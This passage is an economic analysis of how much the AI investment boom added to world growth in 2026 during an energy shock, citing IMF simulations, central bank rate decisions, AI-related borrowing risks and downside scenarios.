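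The simulation only approximates growth without AI investment, because it starts from the April forecast and the boom has grown since then. It also models a fall in spending after companies have built up their capacity, which may hurt suppliers more than if they had never expanded.

The IMF team then added a 20 percent fall in American share prices, tighter credit and higher long-term interest rates, and world output ended up 1.2 percent lower. This larger figure is not an estimate of what AI investment contributes, because without the boom share prices would not have risen so far and there would have been no crash.

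The team also simulated an additional surge in American AI investment, which raises American GDP by 0.2 percent in 2026 and 0.5 percent in 2027, and world output by 0.3 percent in 2026–27. In both simulations, a substantial change in AI investment moves world output by two or three tenths of a percent. The two estimates are not independent, though, because they come from the same model and rest on similar assumptions about imports.

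### Why AI does not explain the gap with the adverse scenario

In April, IMF staff calculated that world growth would fall to 2.5 percent in 2026 if oil averaged about $100 a barrel. In October, they assumed an oil price of $95.74 but forecast growth of 3.1 percent, which Lawder noted was about even with the most optimistic April scenario. The 0.6-point difference may not be due entirely to AI investment.

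Most of that gap has other causes. Just before the war, the country teams already expected growth to be 0.1 point higher than in the January forecast, which was the scenario's starting point. In the scenario, shocks to inflation expectations and credit lowered growth by about 0.35 point, but most of that loss did not occur. In July, IMF staff found that inflation expectations for 2027 had moved little and that financial conditions had eased since early April. Borrowing costs have risen since then, but the October inflation forecast of 4.7 percent is still well below the scenario's 5.4 percent.

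Energy was also cheaper than in the scenario. The assumed oil price has risen almost nine-tenths as much since January as it did in the scenario, but by July gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen far less than the scenario assumed.

The table gives a rough account of the gap. Only the first and last rows are IMF figures.

| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| World growth in the adverse scenario | 2.5 |
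| Stronger economy before the war | +0.1 |
| Less damage from inflation expectations and credit | +0.3 |
| Lower oil and gas prices | +0.1 |
| Unexpected AI investment and everything else | +0.1 |
| World growth in the October baseline | 3.1 |

The 0.1-point remainder is small compared with the possible errors in the other rows, so it is weak evidence by itself. It is consistent, though, with the total from the hardware exporters' upgrades.

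A comparison with April's reference forecast allows for a larger AI effect. That forecast was also 3.1 percent, but it assumed oil at $82. In the adverse scenario, an oil price about $38 higher than in January's forecast, together with more expensive gas and food, lowered growth by about 0.45 point. At that rate, the further $13.50 rise between April and October should have lowered growth by about 0.15 point. The forecast did not fall, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the loss. Upgrades for hardware exporters added 0.09 point and India's upgrade added 0.04, which together offset almost all of it. The close match is partly coincidence, because the longer closure also cut Gulf output and other forecasts changed too.

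### What the money would otherwise have financed

All these estimates depend on what companies, workers and lenders would have done without the boom. If American technology companies had not built data centers, they might have paid larger dividends, bought back shares or borrowed less. Some of that money would have financed other investment, including some of the houses and warehouses that the boom may have displaced.

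How much lower growth would have been without AI investment depends on how easily people and machines can move to other work. In the United States, other builders would probably have hired many of the electricians who now wire data centers, so the loss to GDP could have been small.

Taiwan has less room to adjust. A factory that assembles AI servers cannot switch to making furniture, and no other customer would have bought nearly as many advanced processors. Taiwanese companies would eventually have invested in other products, but not within a year. Taiwan would probably have lost most of its extra growth in 2026.

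Without AI customers, South Korea's memory chips would have been much cheaper, and phone and laptop makers would have bought more of them. At first, South Korea would therefore have lost much more income than real GDP, and phone buyers around the world would have gained.

The IMF's model includes some of these responses, because its central banks lower interest rates when demand falls. In the weighted sums, Furman's estimate for the United States allows for higher interest rates, but the assumptions for Taiwan and South Korea compare growth with its usual pace and leave out what might have replaced the boom. If other spending had replaced half of AI's contribution everywhere, the high total in the table would fall from 0.35 point to less than 0.2.

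The absence of AI investment could matter more over a longer period. In *全球经济何以如此有韧性* (2026), the economist Nouriel Roubini gives four reasons for the world economy's resilience: pressure from financial markets on the Trump administration to drop its most harmful policies, flexible trade and energy supplies, government and central bank responses, and the AI investment boom. He considers AI the most important and describes it as a large, lasting improvement in what the world can produce.

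The estimates for 2026 do not support Roubini's ranking of AI first. The IMF estimates that adjustments in energy markets saved 0.6 percentage point of growth, more than any estimate cited here of AI's contribution in a single year. Roubini's ranking would make more sense if AI raised productivity substantially, which the evidence does not yet show. He is also explaining two years of resilience, including the recovery from the 2025 tariff shock, in which AI may have played a larger part.

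### The likely range

The estimates fit together better than their different methods would suggest.

| Method | Counterfactual | AI's contribution to world growth in 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of national contributions | No boom | 0.1–0.4 |
| Furman's spending figures, applied to the world | No boom | 0.2–0.3 |
| IMF simulation of a fall in AI investment | No boom | 0.2–0.3 |
| Upgrades for hardware exporters since April | No surprise | About 0.1 |
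| Gap with the adverse scenario | No surprise | About 0.1, including other causes |

Without the AI boom, world growth in 2026 would probably have been between 2.7 and 3.0 percent, with 2.8 or 2.9 most likely. If AI investment had only matched February's expectations, growth would have been about 3.0 percent. At market exchange rates, where the IMF's forecast is about half a point lower, the range without the boom would be roughly 2.2 to 2.5 percent.

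The no-boom range is wide mainly because of China and uncertainty about what would have replaced AI spending. The American import share affects the world estimate less than the US estimate. The no-surprise estimate has a narrower range but is more easily changed, because it rests on forecast revisions of a few hundredths of a percentage point. Taiwan's statistics office now expects growth of 13.28 percent, which alone would add another 0.02 point.

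AI investment's whole contribution to growth, 0.2 or 0.3 point, roughly offsets the 0.3 point that the strait's closure still takes off growth after the adjustments in energy markets. But the IMF had expected most of that contribution before the war. Without the unexpected part, about 0.1 point, the forecast would have fallen by 0.4 point since February instead of 0.3, so the unexpected part offset about a quarter of the loss.

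## Inflation, share prices and other threats to the offset

The energy shock lowers growth and AI investment raises it, but both raise prices. Suppose expensive energy lowers a country's output by 0.3 percent and raises its prices by 0.6 percent, while AI investment raises output by 0.3 percent and prices by 0.2 percent. Output is unchanged, but prices are 0.8 percent higher.

A central bank facing only an energy shock can often leave interest rates alone, because weaker spending holds down other prices until energy stops getting more expensive. The more AI investment offsets the shock's effect on growth, the less spending weakens, and the more easily inflation can spread from fuel to wages and other goods. The central bank then has less reason to wait before raising rates.

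### How much each force adds to inflation

So far energy has added far more to inflation than AI. The IMF attributes the rise in world inflation from 4.1 percent in 2025 to 4.7 percent in 2026 mainly to energy and food. In simulations in the IMF's April report, the adverse energy scenario raises world inflation by 1.5 percentage points in 2026, mostly because of energy prices, while an extra surge in AI spending that lifts total American investment by 2 to 4 percent raises American inflation by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

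Chip shortages could make AI's actual effect on inflation larger. By October, the cost of memory chips had begun to raise the prices of goods in some advanced economies. If phones and computers make up 1 percent of household spending and become 20 percent more expensive, consumer prices rise by 0.2 percent, which is noticeable but small next to the effect of fuel. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, also rose in the United States, but IMF staff traced this mainly to travel services.

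AI may matter more for how long inflation lasts. The IMF expects world core inflation of 3.9 percent in 2026 and 3.7 percent in 2027, according to ThaiPublica, so it expects little relief from inflation next year even as oil gets cheaper. In July, IMF staff thought core inflation would return to 2 percent by mid-2027 in Britain and by the end of 2027 in the United States. In October they pushed those dates back to the end of 2027 and mid-2028, Xinhua reported. The longer closure of the strait explains some of the delay, and strong demand probably explains some too.

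### What central banks have done

*Progress and peril*, from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that most central banks had cut interest rates to near-neutral levels, which neither stimulate nor restrain the economy much. They therefore no longer had high rates to help contain inflation when it picked up again.

In July, IMF staff advised central banks to keep real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) roughly constant where the price rises looked temporary. This can still require raising the policy rate. If people expect inflation to be half a point higher and the central bank leaves its rate unchanged, the real rate falls by half a point. Staff said that where AI-driven demand adds to inflation, central banks may have to raise real rates to avoid overheating. They saw room for cuts only if growth weakened considerably and inflation receded.

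The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in three years, whereas the IMF had expected in April that it would cut them. On 28 October the Fed held its rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, and its chair, Kevin Warsh, left open whether it would rise again, according to EconoTimes' *Fed holds rates steady and seeks more evidence on inflation* (2026). Two officials voted for another increase, and investors expected one in December.

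*Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation* (Rugaber, 2026) notes that higher rates won't easily reduce price pressure from AI construction or energy. They cannot reopen a strait to energy shipments, and a company that hopes to earn 20 percent on a data center will build it whether it borrows at 5 percent or 5.25 percent. Higher rates instead burden people buying houses and cars, and smaller businesses.

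The Bank of England had also raised its rate by late November, and markets put the chance of another rise in December at 80 percent, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026). About 6.5 million British households face higher mortgage payments over the next three years. Britain sells little AI hardware, so the boom raises most of these households' interest costs without adding much to their incomes. The Bank of Korea had a more obvious reason to raise rates in July and August, because chip exports were driving growth there.

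### Data centers' demand for electricity

AI could also worsen the energy shock directly, because data centers use a lot of power. The effect on world fuel markets appears small so far. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Power stations burn little oil, so the extra demand hardly affects the price of crude.

Data centers are more closely linked to natural gas, since gas plants supply about 40 percent of American electricity. If American data centers used another 100 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of what they used in 2023, and gas plants generated all of it, the plants would burn a little under 2 percent of the country's gas output. That would raise American gas prices somewhat, but it would have little effect on prices in Tokyo as long as American export plants ran at full capacity anyway. New data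 centers in Japan or Malaysia compete more directly for the liquefied gas that the war has made scarce.

Local electricity prices provide the clearest evidence. PJM, the largest American power market, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from $29 per megawatt-day to $270 for the year that began in June 2025, and to $329 for the following year. PJM's independent monitor attributed most of the cost in the first of those years to data centers, including planned ones. But these payments are only part of an electricity bill. Electricity makes up about 2.5 percent of American consumer spending, so a 5 percent rise in power prices nationwide would add only about 0.1 percentage point to inflation, and only once.

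The IMF treats AI's effect on energy prices mainly as a future risk. In April, its staff called for more power supply to contain that potential effect. In October, they raised the opposite concern, that energy limits could slow the AI boom. Power shortages are more likely to slow it than high prices. A data center that draws one gigawatt costs around $50 billion with its chips, while a year's electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour costs about $0.6 billion. Its owner can afford to pay twice as much for power but cannot run the chips without a grid connection.

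### The IMF's scenario of an AI reversal

In January, IMF staff estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would lower world growth by 0.4 percentage point. Their much harsher April scenario combined a fall in AI investment with a retreat by investors from risky assets. The investment part alone gives the best available estimate of what growth would be without the boom.

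| Shock | What the scenario assumes | Effect on world output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Less AI investment | Total American investment falls 3% | −0.2 to −0.3 |
| Lower share prices and tighter credit | Shares fall 20% in the US and 15% elsewhere; companies pay 0.5 to 1 point more to borrow | −0.6 to −0.7 |
| Higher long-term interest rates | Up 0.3–0.5 point in advanced economies and 0.75–1 point in emerging markets | −0.3 |
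| Less demand for American assets | The dollar falls 6% | About 0 |
| **All four in 2026** | | **−1.2** |

Only about a fifth of the damage in the scenario comes from lost investment. The rest comes from investors' reaction to it, which is much harder to predict. The assumed fall in American share prices is about half as large as the fall after the dot-com boom, so the scenario is far from the worst case.

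The United States suffers most, with output 1.5 percent lower in 2026. The euro area loses 1 percent and China 0.3 percent. Europe gains little from the AI boom but would lose a lot if the boom ended, because it would share in the financial losses and a weaker dollar would make its exports more expensive. China loses less in the model because its managed currency falls along with the dollar.

These regional figures don't show which economies are most exposed. Taiwan would surely lose much more than China, because most of AI's large contribution to its growth would disappear if its hardware exports merely stopped rising.

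Subtracting 1.2 points from the April forecast of 3.1 percent leaves world growth of 1.9 percent, just below the IMF's threshold for a global recession. The severe energy scenario has almost the same effect in its first year, though it does more harm in the second.

The IMF's October risk assessment includes a scenario for commodity and bond markets. Staff also warned that month that asset prices could fall broadly if investors' mood changed, even without news about AI or the war. But a reassessment of AI was still one of the main risks they identified. If hopes for profits and productivity prove too high, AI investment "could slow sharply", according to the passage IANS quoted.

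### From share prices to factories

AI shares could fall even if the technology works well. In April, IMF staff pointed out that competition could reduce AI companies' profit margins even if the productivity gains arrived. Shareholders would then get less than they had paid for, because customers would receive more of the gains through lower prices. The investment that supports growth in 2026 could shrink as a result.

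Companies that depend on outside money would cut spending first. A young AI company with no profits pays for computing by selling shares, and when its share price halves, it has to sell twice as many to raise the same amount. Data center developers that rely on loans would face higher interest or find no lender. The largest technology companies could keep investing for longer out of their profits, but shareholders might press them to stop.

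Consumption would fall soon afterward because shareholders would feel poorer. In the April scenario, American consumption falls by 1 percent of GDP in 2026, and consumption elsewhere falls by 0.5 to 0.7 percent.

A fall in AI investment would affect hardware exporters at different speeds. Memory prices could drop within weeks, so South Korea's export income would fall before its factories slowed. Taiwan's server makers would fill existing orders and then cut production. Foreign investors would probably sell shares in both countries, which would weaken their currencies and make imported oil more expensive while chip income was falling.

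Technology shares in South Korea and the United States had already been volatile when the IMF issued its October report. Its staff warned that stock markets dominated by AI companies could be vulnerable to "a broad repricing." Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, said an AI correction was just one of several risks, along with rising bond yields and cyberattacks, the Associated Press reported. By late November AI shares had fallen sharply, but the Bank of England still considered valuations high on some measures and dependent on AI companies earning the profits investors expect, according to now 財經's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

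### The borrowing behind the boom

Borrowing makes a fall in AI shares more dangerous because companies have to pay interest on their debt, whereas they can skip dividends. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud computing companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. This is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chipmakers and data center operators included, the total is more than the governments of some large countries borrow, including Britain's.

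The $305 billion is only about 15 percent of the $2 trillion that the IMF thinks AI investment could reach this year. The largest companies still pay for much of their construction out of profits. The Bank of England expects companies to need more outside finance in 2027, and expects this financing to spread into riskier loans and private credit, where funds lend directly to companies and disclose little.

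The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, for example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company. The AI company spends the money on computing from a cloud provider, which then buys the chipmaker's chips. All three can report growing business, but little of the money comes from people who use AI. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a source of orders.

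AI borrowers also compete with other borrowers for savings, which the Bank of England thinks may be raising real interest rates worldwide. Government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. British officials attribute the rise in yields there mainly to expectations of higher central bank rates, which reflect expensive energy and resilient growth. Fiscal and political uncertainty played a larger part in France.

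The Bank's evidence is less alarming than its warnings. Investors changed their minds about AI profits several times between July and November, yet trouble in one market spread little to others, and the British financial system held up. Those episodes don't show what would happen if a large AI borrower could not repay its debts.

### A longer war and an AI correction together

A longer war makes a correction in AI share prices more likely because it would keep inflation and interest rates high, and investors value distant profits less when rates are high. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth $61 today at an interest rate of 5 percent but $56 at 6 percent. Much of the expected profit from AI is that far away, so a one-point rise in interest rates could lower its value by 9 percent even if investors' views of the technology stayed the same.

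The table roughly estimates the combined effect. In the longer war, oil is at $125 in 2027, as in the IMF's severe scenario, instead of $87. Scaling that scenario's energy effect to the smaller price rise gives a loss of about 0.4 point of growth. If the six Gulf Cooperation Council economies fail to grow, instead of expanding 9.1 percent, world growth loses another 0.2 point. The AI reversal subtracts the full 1.2 points, as in the April scenario.

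| | World growth in 2027 (%) |
|---|---|
| IMF baseline, October | 3.4 |
| Longer war | 2.8 |
| AI reversal with a flight from risk | 2.2 |
| Both | 1.6 |

Growth falls below 2 percent only if both shocks hit together. The result could be worse than the sum of the two, because each shock would make it harder to respond to the other. In the AI scenario, inflation and interest rates in the United States end up lower than in the forecast, which softens the fall. In the severe energy scenario, the Fed raises its rate to half a point above the forecast in 2026 and a full point above it in 2027. A central bank facing both shocks would have to choose between fighting inflation and supporting the economy.

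South Korea would lose chip income that is now several times what it spends on oil. Governments that have already borrowed to subsidize fuel would have less room to help. Bank of England officials likewise see a growing risk that several weaknesses will hit at the same time.

An AI crash would probably lower the price of oil, because a struggling world economy uses less of it. That would help importers such as Kenya and India, though falling exports and nervous lenders could easily cost them more than they saved on oil.

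### How growth could beat the forecast

The IMF's October forecast, like its earlier ones, assumes that AI demand will cool, but so far it has not. If demand stays strong, growth will probably be higher than forecast, but so will inflation and debt. In July, IMF staff listed exceptionally strong AI spending as an upside risk and warned that enthusiasm for AI could also lead to financial instability.

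If AI raised productivity more than expected, companies could produce more with the same workers without raising prices, and AI would begin to reduce inflation instead of adding to it. Besides the near-term gain of up to 0.3 percentage point, IMF staff estimated in April that faster adoption could add 0.1 to 0.8 point to world growth in the medium term. The top of that range is far larger than any estimate of what AI investment contributes now. But according to the October report, productivity gains are large in studies of particular tasks and modest in data for whole economies, and nothing suggests that this gap will close within a year.

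An early recovery in energy supply looks more likely, given how far Gulf exports had recovered by November. It would raise growth and lower inflation, though the gain in growth may be modest because the baseline already has the strait reopening in March. The severe scenario's figures imply that world growth would be about 0.1 point higher if oil averaged $75 in 2027 instead of $87. The indirect benefit could be larger, because lower inflation would let central banks stop raising rates, and cheaper credit would help AI companies carry their debts.
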